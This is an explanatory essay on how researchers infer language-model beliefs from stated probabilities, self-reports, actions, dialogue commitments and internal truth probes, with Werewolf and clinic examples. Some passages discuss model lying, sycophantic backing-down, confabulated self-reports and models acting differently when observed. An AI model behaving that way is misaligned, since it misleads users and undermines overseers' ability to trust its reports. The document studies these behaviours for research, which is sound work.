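# Inferring What Language Models Believe from Self-Reports, Behaviour and Dialogue Commitments

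## Statements, self-reports, actions and commitments

Large language models are computer programs that produce text. Systems built on them, such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions, describe themselves, operate other software and argue with people at length. Computer scientists, economists and philosophers disagree about whether these systems believe anything and how to find out what they believe. The available evidence is what a model writes when asked, what it does when it has a choice, and what it continues to defend as a conversation gets longer. These can conflict. For example, a model may put the chance of an event at 70%, act as though the chance were small, and drop the claim once a user objects.

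### How a chat model produces text

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of text. The philosopher David Chalmers (2023) gives this definition in his lecture *Can Large Language Models Think?*, with the example that a model assigns "dog" a probability above 99% after "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The probabilities come from a neural network, which is in effect a huge arithmetical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, developers feed the network text from all over the internet and repeatedly adjust the weights so that the word that came next in the text gets a higher probability.

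To write a reply, the program computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. The chance of drawing a token is proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the network's score for that token and T is a setting called temperature. When T is near zero, the program nearly always draws the top-scoring token. At higher temperatures, it draws lower-scoring tokens more often. The same question can therefore get "70%" on one run and "55%" on the next, which is one reason not to infer a belief from a single reply.

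A language model's context window is the text from which the network computes the next token. In a chat, it holds the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the weights stay frozen while a person uses the model. Anything the model retains from earlier turns therefore comes from the transcript.

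The blogger Congdon (2025) observes in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that some versions of GPT-5 send individual messages to different internal models. The second model receives a transcript that includes the first model's answer and continues from there. Congdon expects that even two models taking turns token by token would produce a coherent reply, though he has not tried it. A chat model that repeats an earlier claim may therefore only be continuing the transcript, whereas a person who did so would presumably be remembering something.

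If a researcher asks a model for a probability and then for a decision in the same conversation, the model can see its earlier answer when it decides, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that they reflect the same belief. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, therefore put the two questions in separate context windows. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, showed each model its own earlier rating to isolate the effect of one new message on its suspicions, but they concede that the rating may act as an anchor.

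A network trained only on internet text continues whatever it receives, and may well follow a question with three more questions. Developers train it further, on sample dialogues and on ratings of its replies, until it writes like a helpful assistant. This training bears directly on first-person sentences, since "I'm not certain" and "I try to be honest" are things developers want an assistant to write. Yamin and colleagues warn that it could also lead a model to state systematically distorted probabilities while something else governs its decisions.

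### One game, four kinds of evidence

In the party game Werewolf, one or more players are secretly werewolves and the rest side with the village. At night the werewolves kill someone, and by day the survivors talk, accuse each other and vote somebody out. The game suits research on belief because players must form a view about something they cannot see, then talk and act on that view. For example, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) uses Werewolf transcripts to test whether a single hidden number can predict a model's answers to many different questions.

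Suppose that a model plays a villager in a seven-player game, and a researcher asks it whether another player, Dana, is the werewolf.

A model's answer "There is a 70% chance that Dana is the werewolf" is a *first-order statement*, meaning a statement about the world. Dana's card shows whether she is the werewolf, but it cannot refute the 70% estimate. To test such estimates, a researcher has to collect many players to whom the model assigns 70% and check whether about seven in ten are werewolves. The literature often calls such a number the model's "reported" or "elicited" belief, a convenient but slightly misleading label, since the statement is about Dana and does not mention the model.

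The model adds, "I am fairly sure, and I don't bow to pressure." This sentence is a *self-report* because it is about the model itself. It describes a present state (being fairly sure) and a standing tendency (not bowing to pressure). Dana's card is not direct evidence about either. To check the tendency, somebody has to put pressure on the model and observe how it responds.

The model votes at the end of the day. The vote is *behavioural evidence*, a choice the model makes without being asked to describe itself.

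The players argue for ten turns before the vote. The model opens by accusing Dana. When another player asks for reasons, the model cites Dana's silence after the first killing and a false claim about her role. In the fourth turn, it concedes that two others were just as silent. In the seventh, it withdraws the charge about her role but keeps the accusation. A *commitment* is a claim that a speaker has put forward or accepted in a dialogue and must defend or withdraw when challenged. Philosophers of dialogue imagine a running list of each speaker's commitments, called the commitment store.

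The prompts in *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026) separate belief, speech and vote. A model playing the werewolf receives a number for its current trust in other players, chooses a role to pose as and a player to cast suspicion on, and later returns an updated number with its vote. Its speech is meant to disguise its role, so it is clearly not a report of its belief. But the model also wrote the number labelled "belief" in response to a prompt, so we can't assume that the number shows what the model believes either.

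### How the four come apart

In human conversation, a statement about the world normally implies a self-report that the speaker believes it. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed in 1942 that nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves can be true. The standard explanation is that people who assert something also vouch that they believe it. If models followed this rule, an observer could treat "Dana is the werewolf" as equivalent to "I believe that Dana is the werewolf".

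Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested how 12 models judge Moorean sentences. They wrote each of 200 propositions in a harmless, a Moorean and a flatly contradictory version. Every model except Claude Haiku with reasoning switched on ranked the Moorean version between the other two, as people do. The models also responded to whether the speaker was asserting the first half of the sentence. When the story had a pupil read it off a worksheet instead, acceptance of the Moorean sentence rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without, compared with 6 and 15 for an ordinary sentence.

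Zheng and colleagues then asked the models what a speaker in a given state of mind could say, and what state of mind the speaker of a given sentence could be in. The two sets of answers should match. For a speaker who believes the opposite of what her evidence shows, the models allowed only assertions in line with her belief. Yet when asked who might utter the Moorean sentence, which asserts what the evidence shows, they included that same speaker. Their written reasoning suggests that they were applying a remembered rule, since the Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of cases. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers. The experiment concerned a fictional speaker, Robin, so it leaves open whether models themselves assert only what they believe. But an observer cannot assume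 that they do and treat every statement as an implicit self-report.

A model that puts the chance that Dana is the werewolf at 70% and then votes to spare her may not be contradicting itself. Suppose voting out a werewolf benefits the village by b and voting out an innocent player harms it by c. If p is the probability that Dana is the werewolf, voting against her has positive expected value when pb > (1 − p)c, or p > c/(b + c). If losing a villager is three times as bad as catching the werewolf is good, the threshold is 75%, and a model at 70% is right to spare her. Actions depend on both beliefs and preferences, so an observer who sees only the vote cannot separate the two.

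Bets with fixed payoffs leave fewer ways to explain a mismatch between what a model says and what it does. Smolin and Wilder describe a model that gives an event a 60% probability and then refuses a bet on it at 2:1 odds. The bet wins two points or loses one, so its average value is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points, and it would be positive at any probability above a third. The model might still have refused because it is averse to risk, or the 60% may have played no part in its choice. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) distinguishes three explanations for a poor action: a wrong belief about the situation, unsuitable preferences, or a failure to turn available beliefs and preferences into action. It uses a grid world, a toy environment in which the experimenters know the best move at every step, unlike in Werewolf.

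Actions can also carry more information than statements. If a model's stated probabilities captured all its evidence, then among the players it rates as 70% likely to be wolves, the ones it votes against should be wolves no more often than the ones it spares. Yamin and colleagues ran the medical equivalent of this test and found that the models' decisions contained information about the true diagnosis that their stated probabilities left out, although the discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

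The ten turns of argument test the claim "I don't bow to pressure", but a change of position under argument can be either learning or giving in, and the transcript of a single exchange often fits both. In the games that Yang and colleagues studied, observing models rated their suspicion of each player on a scale from −3 to +3. A direct accusation raised suspicion of the accused by an average of 0.98 points when a villager made it and 0.74 when a werewolf did. Any sensible listener would shift somewhat, since an accusation is some evidence and the listener does not know who the wolves are. However, suspicion still moved the accuser's way on average when the listener already distrusted the accuser, which looks less sensible, though the larger models resisted better. All 40 configurations were open-weight, with at most 120 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for the strongest commercial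 systems.

These four kinds of output can disagree. A model might state a 70% probability that Dana is guilty, claim to be firm, drop the accusation in the ninth turn after two players protest without offering any new reason, and then vote her out. Perhaps it believed in her guilt throughout and backed down in conversation only to avoid conflict. Perhaps it had lost the belief, and its vote followed the "70%" still in its context window. Or perhaps nothing stable ever lay behind the four outputs. Calling one of them the belief would be arbitrary, and theories of belief don't agree on which to choose. Some tie belief to whatever best predicts action, some to a wide range of dispositions, and some to representations inside the system.

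### Why the answer matters

If a model writes "Dana is the werewolf" when Dana is innocent, the same words could be a mistake, a lie or sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. The model is mistaken if it believes the sentence, lying if it believes she is innocent and wants the others to think otherwise, and sycophantic if it believes she is innocent but agreed because the user sounded so certain. Smolin and Wilder stress that deception requires *knowingly* misleading someone, and they point out that MASK, a benchmark for lying in language models, presupposes beliefs that a tester can elicit and compare with the model's statements.

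That assumption is hard to justify. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that changing the context easily changes a model's beliefs, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A false statement in Werewolf, where players are expected to bluff, may be weak evidence of what the same model would tell a patient or an auditor.

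Ordinary engineering questions also depend on what a model believes. Yamin and colleagues describe a medical assistant that fails to ask a patient a follow-up question. It may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may treat questions as a burden on the patient, and a developer who can't tell which won't know what to fix. In a separate essay, Wilder adds that people also need to know if notions like belief don't usefully apply to models, because much of their intuitive reasoning about these systems would then fail and many questions about "alignment" would be ill-posed.

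### Quasi-belief

Discussions of this topic tend to stall on the word "belief". Jessica Hullman's *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* satirises this with a speaker who tries to present a study of models' decisions to an audience that objects to the term. The speaker retreats to "subjective distributions", then "risk representations", then "pseudo-probability vectors". With two minutes left, the speaker announces that the preferences revealed put nearly all their weight on "semantic hygiene", and the audience objects to that as well. The speaker also makes the fair point that the beliefs people report also vary with the method of asking and don't always explain what they do.

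Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns that words such as "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see these systems as more human-like than they are. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that evolution has disposed people to attribute beliefs and desires to anything that seems to act rationally, because doing so helps them predict what it will do. The impression that a chatbot believes something, however vivid, is therefore weak evidence that it does.

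In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes the systems people converse with as "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". In the definition Congdon quotes, a system has a quasi-belief that p if it is "behaviorally interpretable as believing ..." under an appropriate scheme of interpretation. Some philosophers hold that this is all there is to believing. Chalmers adopts their definition without the claim that it captures belief, so the term can be used while it remains open whether models have real beliefs.

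As Chalmers admits, a system needs very little to have quasi-beliefs. A Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner, has them about the shape of the apartment. Congdon thinks this dilutes the idea too far. His stronger objection is that a model's quasi-beliefs flip as soon as it is told to play a villain, so what looked like a psychological state may be a prediction of what a character in that context would write. Chalmers responds to worries about instability by arguing that interpretation needs only a core of consistent behaviour, and that current models have one. Experiments can measure how large that core is and test whether it survives a change of prompt.

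With this term, an observer can ask, without first settling what minds are, whether the model in the Werewolf game quasi-believes that Dana is the werewolf. How to weigh the stated 70% against the abandoned accusation and the vote depends on the "appropriate" scheme of interpretation, which the definition doesn't specify.

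## Theories of belief and the evidence each accepts

Philosophers disagree about what evidence would show that a system has a belief. Interpretationists look for the beliefs that best predict what the system does, dispositionalists look at the whole pattern of how it would act and react, and representationalists look for the belief inside the system. Sceptics doubt that any of this evidence could show that a language model believes something.

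### Interpretationism

Interpretationists hold that a system has the beliefs and desires that best predict its actions on the assumption that it is rational. In Dennett's procedure for finding them, an observer works out what the system ought to believe given its situation, and what it ought to want given its purpose. The observer then predicts that the system will do whatever would satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true. If the predictions keep succeeding and no rival set of beliefs and desires does as well, Dennett sees no further question about whether the system *really* believes.

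Donald Davidson considered an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language and has to work out the meanings of the words and the speaker's beliefs together. As Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, he thought this requires a principle of charity, the assumption that the speaker is mostly right. The interpreter starts with obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, before moving on to less obvious ones, such as monetary policy. The philosopher David Lewis preferred a version in which the interpreter also attributes to the speaker the errors the interpreter would have made with the same evidence and training. Lewis's version seems to fit language models better, because the internet text they are trained on includes popular misconceptions.

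The main argument for interpretationism is that it matches how people find out what others believe. Friends and juries do this from words and actions, without access to brains.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply interpretationism to a puzzle about names. They consider the idea that a model, like a photocopier or a printing press, transmits content but creates none. This idea can account for new sentences, which can inherit their meaning from the human text they derive from. It is harder to explain how a model could invent a name for something nobody has named before. When a person coins a name, it refers to a particular thing because the person intends it to, and a photocopier has no intentions. The interpretationist's simple solution is that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions if the hypothesis that it has them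 explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald acknowledge that very simple creatures could pass this test too.

An interpretationist would test whether a model believes p by checking whether attributing that belief improves predictions of the model's behaviour. A researcher could record a few hundred of the model's choices, then try to predict the next hundred, first from the best set of beliefs and desires that includes p and then from the best set that leaves it out. The more p improves the predictions, the stronger the case that the model believes it. Smolin and Wilder ran a similar statistical test and concluded that belief is a useful abstraction for predicting highly capable models, at least in medical screening, the game Werewolf and the forecasting of social science experiments.

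An observer can use beliefs to predict behaviour only by pairing them with desires, and it is unclear what, if anything, a model wants. For Goldstein and Levinstein, the crucial question is therefore whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting a goal. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* they argue that models' behaviour in games suggests the planning that beliefs and desires make possible, but they judge the evidence on dispositions to act inconclusive. Their conclusion matters beyond interpretationism because nearly every theory of belief requires some dispositions to act.

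### Dispositionalism

For a dispositionalist, to believe something is to be disposed to act, speak and react in the ways typical of that belief. Being an extravert likewise consists in acting and reacting like one, whatever goes on in the brain. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, uses the example of someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. She says so if asked, refuses to wear them, feels revolted at the sight of them and thinks less of a friend's taste for buying a pair. Each disposition holds only if nothing interferes. She may hide her opinion to spare the friend's feelings, and she may even wear plaid dungarees to repel a suitor, because she believes they are hideous. No finite list captures the whole pattern, but ordinary people recognise it easily, as they do with personality traits.

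Schwitzgebel calls the wider family of such views *superficialism*, because they make belief depend on readily observable facts and not on brain states or low-level architecture. He illustrates its extreme form with a figure of solid balsa wood that would always act and react exactly like a person who finds plaid dungarees hideous. Interpretationists and philosophers who define belief by outward behaviour both have to say that the figure believes plaid dungarees are hideous. No such figure could exist, but the example shows that these theories place few requirements on a believer's internal structure.

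Schwitzgebel himself demands more, because he counts conscious experiences, such as a feeling of surprise or a sentence in inner speech, among the typical reactions, along with tendencies to draw conclusions and form intentions. For him, a balsa-wood figure that felt nothing or a language model that isn't conscious would be an in-between case, since it has one important part of the pattern but lacks another.

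His argument for ignoring architecture relies partly on imagined cases. In one, an alien recoils from an advertisement for plaid dungarees, would never buy a pair except as a joke, and has the feelings to match, but its internal machinery is nothing like a human's. He expects most people would say that the alien believes the dungarees are hideous. They would say that a creature with human machinery but none of these reactions lacks that belief. He also says that people care what others believe because they care what others will do, feel and infer. If "believe" applied only to creatures with human architecture, people would soon invent a broader, more useful word that covered the alien too.

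Some philosophers, including Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, find this unscientific and want a theory of belief to describe the underlying machinery. Schwitzgebel replies that such a theory would cover only humans, or perhaps mammals, and would rule out AI belief before anyone had investigated it. That is a good reply to a definition that mentions human neurons, but it has less force against a representationalist who requires only an internal state with a certain role, since many kinds of machinery could contain one.

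To avoid having to settle whether models are conscious, Schwitzgebel introduces "belief\*", pronounced "belief-star", a version of belief without the conscious part. A language model might have the belief\* that p if it meets five rough conditions:

- When someone asks it about p directly, it consistently answers p or something to that effect.
- It frequently brings up p in other output where p is relevant, for instance when p supports the answer to a different question.
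- It rarely denies p, professes ignorance of p or denies what plainly follows from p.
- When p and its other beliefs\* plainly imply q, and q matters to what it is about to write, it commonly writes q or enters a state that makes q likelier later on.
- These dispositions stay fairly stable unless it receives new evidence against p.

This list gives an experimenter specific things to test, which Chalmers's definition of quasi-belief does not. In March 2025, Schwitzgebel tried a little of this by asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The model answered iron, gave iron the atomic number 27, then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He inferred that it probably had no belief\* on the matter, though he thought models came close enough to having beliefs\* about common knowledge, such as the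 capital of France. Newer models may well not repeat this error, but the method matters more than the result. It assesses each proposition separately, so a model can be found to have beliefs\* about Paris but none about cobalt.

### Four criteria for a belief inside the model

Representationalists hold that believing p means having an internal representation of p that plays the right causal role. On this view, two systems that behave identically could differ in what they believe.

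Herrmann and Levinstein don't insist that every believer needs such a representation. They argue for looking inside a model because the usual ways of measuring belief from the outside work badly on it. Economists, for example, elicit honest probabilities from people by paying them under the Brier rule. A person who announces probability x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² if it doesn't. If she thinks the probability is q, she expects 1 − q(1 − x)² − (1 − q)x² dollars. This is highest when x = q, so she does best by telling the truth. A model can't collect the money, and it isn't clear that it would care about money if it could.

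Herrmann and Levinstein also argued that models' behaviour is too limited to reveal their beliefs, since models don't plan far ahead and can only produce text. This argument is weaker now. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point to systems that search the web, work in coding environments and send e-mails, which gives an observer many more choices to study. Models also still allow a kind of internal access that people don't. Anyone who has a model's weights can read every number it computes, change any of them, and restart it from the same state as often as they like.

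As a network processes a sentence, each stage of the computation, or layer, produces a long list of numbers called activations. The standard tool for reading them is a probe, a small separate program that receives the activations but not the sentence and guesses some property of what the network is processing. The simplest kind computes w·h + b, where h is the list of activations, w is another list of numbers and b is a single number. Researchers fit w and b to labelled examples. If the labels are "true" and "false", a positive result means the probe guesses "true". The list w defines a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction a sentence's activations lie.

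Goldstein and Levinstein take their main example of probing from the board game Othello. Li and colleagues trained a language model only on lists of moves, without describing the rules or the board, and it learned to continue them with legal moves. They then used probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank from the model's activations, with an error rate of only 1.7%. The model apparently predicted moves by keeping track of the board.

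Likewise, a probe for truth should find a tag that the model uses to mark sentences as true or false and to decide what to write. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for telling whether a probe has found such a tag, and a representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* requires that the readings be mostly correct where the model ought to have true beliefs. Beliefs are worth attributing only if they help explain why models do so well, and false beliefs wouldn't. This applies Davidson's principle of charity to activations instead of speech. However, a probe can be accurate for the wrong reason. Researchers can test accuracy only on settled facts, which are also easy to verify online and widely accepted by scientists, so the probe may be detecting one of those properties instead. Azaria and Mitchell built probes that exceeded 80% accuracy on common facts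 such as "Paris is the capital of France". Herrmann and Levinstein showed that these probes' accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, roughly chance, once the test included sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Including some negated sentences in training didn't restore their accuracy.

*Coherence* requires that the readings fit together. A model that strongly believes p should strongly disbelieve not-p, and its reading for "the cup is to the right of the dog" should match the one for "the dog is to the left of the cup". The same probe should also work on compound sentences. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to one. Burns and colleagues based a method of finding beliefs largely on this idea, and it too proved fragile. Coherence is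 too easy to satisfy, because readings that track "most Westerners believe this" might fit together almost as neatly as readings that track truth.

*Uniformity* requires that the same way of reading the activations work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein defend it on practical grounds. A researcher who wants to know what a model believes about a disputed question has no labelled answers to fit a new probe on, so a probe fitted on other subjects has to work there too. They accept that a model might track truth piecemeal and in some sense have beliefs without meeting this criterion.

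*Use* requires that the model use the representation as a belief when it decides what to write. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model asked whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. Researchers find the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and push them towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was relying on what they changed. The test is difficult in practice because nobody knows in enough detail how a model produces its output. True beliefs would help both a model that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive, but the two would write very different things.

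### What the probes found

Bürger and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for why some probes fail on negated sentences. They found that truth occupies two directions in the activations, a general truth direction G and a direction P whose sign depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. True affirmative sentences lie towards G + P and false ones towards −(G + P), while true negated sentences lie towards G − P and false ones towards −(G − P). A probe trained only on affirmative sentences will tend to measure along G + P. On a true negated sentence it reads (G + P)·(G − P) = |G|² − |P|², which is close to zero if the two directions are about equally strong, so the probe can't reliably tell whether the sentence is true. A probe that separates G from P doesn't have this problem. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Bürger and colleagues' classifier reached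 94% accuracy on clear truths and falsehoods, using activations from layer 12 of the small model Llama-3-8B.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four criteria together. They applied linear probes to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, and to individual attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The large models were strongly sensitive to truth, which supports accuracy. Steering activations along the direction a probe had found reliably changed the models' behaviour, which supports use. Coherence was only moderate across the models. Probes trained on diverse data found directions that were consistent across subjects, with particularly encouraging results for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs according to some standard but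 undemanding theories, such as minimal functionalism, which defines a belief by a fairly simple causal role.

These results are much more favourable to representationalism than the early failures were, but they don't support all four criteria equally. The moderate score for coherence is a weakness, since a representation that changes with the wording may be partly a representation of the wording. The finding on uniformity depends on diverse training data. The most valuable kind of uniformity would let a researcher train a probe on statements about cities and then trust it on statements about medicine.

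Evidence that a model uses a representation is also easy to overread. Mendozza and Søgaard found that steering along a probe's direction reliably changes what a model does, which makes it hard to dismiss the representation as a by-product the model doesn't use. But amplifying a representation of "the answer I am about to give" would also change the answer, and that representation wouldn't have to be a belief about the world. The imagined umbrella test is stricter because it alters one fact and looks for the effect on a decision that depends on it.

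### Whether internal evidence needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede think that the trouble with probes goes beyond imperfect scores. Their main argument turns on the difference between believing something and accepting it, which they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A family on a tight budget may plan its holiday as though every hotel will charge the top rate, without believing that they all will. The argument runs roughly as follows:

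1. To find a belief inside a model, researchers list what beliefs characteristically do and look for an internal state that does those things.
2. Acceptances do most of the same things. They influence output, occur in many domains and have to be somewhat coherent.
3. Beliefs stay the same from one practical context to another and respond to evidence, whereas acceptances vary with what is at stake.
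4. Current truth probes are too coarse to detect this difference, because they only learn to match activations to the labels "true" and "false".
5. To detect it, researchers have to vary the stakes and the evidence and observe what the model does.

Friedman and Duede conclude that internal methods cannot establish what a model believes unless researchers ground them in the study of behaviour across many situations. They suggest varying the model's training, standing instructions and available tools, the kind of request it receives, and the contents of its context window.

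They draw a parallel with neuroscience, where Krakauer and colleagues complained in 2017 that new techniques for recording and manipulating neurons had drawn attention away from behaviour. One of their examples is a fish that finds its way in the dark using a weak electric field. Researchers had mapped how it responds to signals that cover its whole body. They learned only by watching it catch prey that such signals come mostly from other fish and that prey produce narrow, local ones. They then tried narrow signals and found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

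The premise about acceptance seems right for the four criteria. A representation of "treat this as true for present purposes" could be accurate, coherent, uniform and useful. The premise about probes is weaker, because a researcher could raise the stakes in a prompt, or add evidence against p, and read the probe each time. If the reading changes with the evidence but not with the stakes, the representation looks like a belief. Friedman and Duede say that designing a dataset for this would be a research task in itself, which makes the test difficult but not impossible.

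A representationalist can also reply that the criterion of use already brings in behaviour, since testing whether a model uses a representation requires altering it and looking at the output. Behaviour is also ambiguous. A vote or a booking reflects desires as well as beliefs, and a model may act differently when it detects that someone is observing it, as Friedman and Duede acknowledge. In that situation, examining the model's internals could reveal what careful observation misses. Their argument is therefore convincing against relying on probes alone, but it doesn't show that behaviour deserves more attention than internal evidence.

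Friedman and Duede are content to leave the question of belief open. They think many practical questions, such as whether to trust a model with a given job, can be answered by observing what it does in a wide enough range of settings. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever object more strongly to internal methods. In Friedman and Duede's summary, they ask readers to imagine a module that constrains what a brain does without being directly involved in its circuits. Recordings of neurons would never find the module, but any explanation of the brain's behaviour would have to include it. Cappelen and Dever conclude that findings about a model's internal mechanisms are neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting its mental states. Friedman and Duede don't go that far, and the example does little to show that real networks contain anything like this module.

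### The sceptics' case

Shanahan bases his warning about the word "believes" on what a bare model does. In his view, someone who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are likely to come next in the kind of text that humans write, and "Neil Armstrong" is the model's answer to that question. A person who believes that Armstrong walked on the Moon can check the claim against the world and give it up if the evidence goes against it, but a bare model has no access to anything outside its text. Shanahan concludes that, however often it is right, a bare model doesn't really know or believe anything.

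Herrmann and Levinstein object to inferring how a system works from its purpose. Developers train a model to predict text, but the model may track the truth in order to do so. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but humans still track the truth about some things, some of the time. In their earlier work on probes, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, they treat whether models have beliefs as a largely empirical question. The Othello model supports their objection, since it was trained to predict moves and developed a representation of the board.

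Cappelen and Dever reply more directly. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe it, they argue that models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. This argument has the advantage of starting from what everyone can observe. But Shanahan holds that the model has only continued a text, so he would deny that it answered the question in the sense the argument needs. *Deflating Deflationism*, a 2025 paper by Alex Grzankowski and colleagues, is more cautious. It considers two ways of debunking the claim that models have minds. One points out how fragile their humanlike behaviour is, and the other explains that behaviour by a process that seems to involve no mind. Shanahan's appeal to text prediction is of the second kind. Grzankowski and colleagues find neither strategy decisive, and they defend attributing undemanding states such as beliefs to models while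 urging more caution about consciousness.

These replies work well against the claim that a text predictor can't have beliefs, but less well against the claim that a bare model can't check its words against the world. The Othello model was given only lists of moves, so its internal board could be only as accurate as those lists. A chat system that can search the web or run a program and read the result is different, because something other than human text can contradict it. Shanahan directs his argument at the bare model, so it doesn't automatically extend to such systems. A sceptic about them would have to show that they ignore the contradiction or respond to it wrongly.

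### A right answer that the model never uses

Suppose a clinic uses a model to answer questions and book appointments. However the question is worded, the model always replies that the clinic is closed on Fridays. Yet it offers patients Friday appointments as readily as appointments on other days, and it never mentions the closure when it plans a week. Does the model believe that the clinic is closed on Fridays?

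An interpretationist has to find beliefs and desires that make sense of the answers and the bookings together. If the model otherwise tries to give patients appointments they can keep, the belief that the clinic is closed on Fridays predicts that it will avoid booking them then, and the prediction fails every time. The observer should instead suppose that the model aims to give the expected reply to questions about opening hours and has no view about Fridays when it books. If there were signs that the model didn't care whether patients found the door locked, the observer could still attribute the belief to it and explain the bookings by this strange indifference.

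On Schwitzgebel's account, the model is an in-between case. It clearly meets his condition about direct questions, but it fails two others because it doesn't bring p into other output where p is relevant and doesn't draw the conclusions that matter to what it is about to write. Whether to call this a belief\* depends on the purpose. A patient who only wants to know the opening hours can say that the model "knows" them, but a manager deciding whether to let it run the diary should not.

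A representationalist would want to see the model's activations during a booking. A probe might show that the model represents "the clinic is closed on Fridays" as true even while it offers a Friday appointment. The representation would then satisfy accuracy, and perhaps coherence and uniformity, but it would satisfy use only for direct questions. Or the representation might be present when someone asks about opening hours and absent during bookings, which would suggest that the model fails to retrieve the fact. Both possibilities produce the same behaviour, but they call for different repairs. Researchers could help confirm the diagnosis by strengthening the representation during a booking. If the Friday appointments then stop, the model can use the information once it is active. If they continue, the part of the model that makes bookings probably doesn't draw on that representation.

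A sceptic like Shanahan won't be surprised by the case, since to him the sentence about Fridays and the list of free appointments are different texts to continue. But a bare model that avoided Fridays wouldn't satisfy him either, because avoiding them could be another likely continuation. Given his argument, a relevant test is whether the model checks the clinic's current hours and stops offering Fridays after a patient writes that she came on Friday and found the door locked.

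## When a self-report counts as introspection

Suppose a patient asks the clinic's model whether it believes that the clinic is closed on Fridays, and it replies, "Yes, I'm confident of that." This self-report may be no evidence of what the model believes. Models learn from text in which people describe what they think and feel, so they can write convincing self-reports whatever is happening inside them.

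In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model said that it had pictured a herd on the savanna and read the poem aloud several times, adjusting the rhythm until it felt right. It can't read anything aloud, and this version didn't draft in private before answering. The model was most likely imitating how human writers talk about their work, though a charitable reader could match parts of the account to real processing, since the rhymes in the opening lines do influence the later ones.

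### The temperature example

Comșa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report. The story about the poem fails this test. Their example of a report that passes is about temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's output is. Developers choose this setting while the model runs, so the model can't have memorised it during training.

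When asked to estimate its temperature, Gemini 1.0 Pro usually denied having one and sometimes took the question to be about body heat. It was then asked to write a short sentence about elephants and judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a sampling temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called this simple and factual, and answered LOW. At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered HIGH.

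The sampling temperature affected the sentence the model wrote, and the model reasoned from that sentence to its report. The temperature therefore helped cause the report, although through text that anyone could read. Comșa and Shanahan still count this as introspection because, on one family of theories, people also learn about their own minds by interpreting themselves much as they interpret others. They use the example to clarify the concept and didn't measure how often such reports are right.

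*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues that this definition is too broad. In its example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She correctly says that she has a fever. Her temperature caused the reading and the reading caused her report, but she hasn't introspected, because the experimenter can read the thermometer just as well.

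Under one proposed definition, an AI system introspects when it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that an outsider without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less. This advantage is called *privileged access*. The definition limits the outsider's computation because anyone with a model's weights and unlimited computing power could recover any of its internal states, and then no model would qualify. The model's reports can contain errors, as long as they are more reliable than an outsider's best guess with no more computation.

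Song and colleagues tested the temperature example on two GPT and two Gemini models. They asked for a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. Every model nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. They then had each model judge the temperature of sentences that it or another model had written at clearly low or clearly high settings. The models did no better than chance, whether the sentences were their own or another model's.

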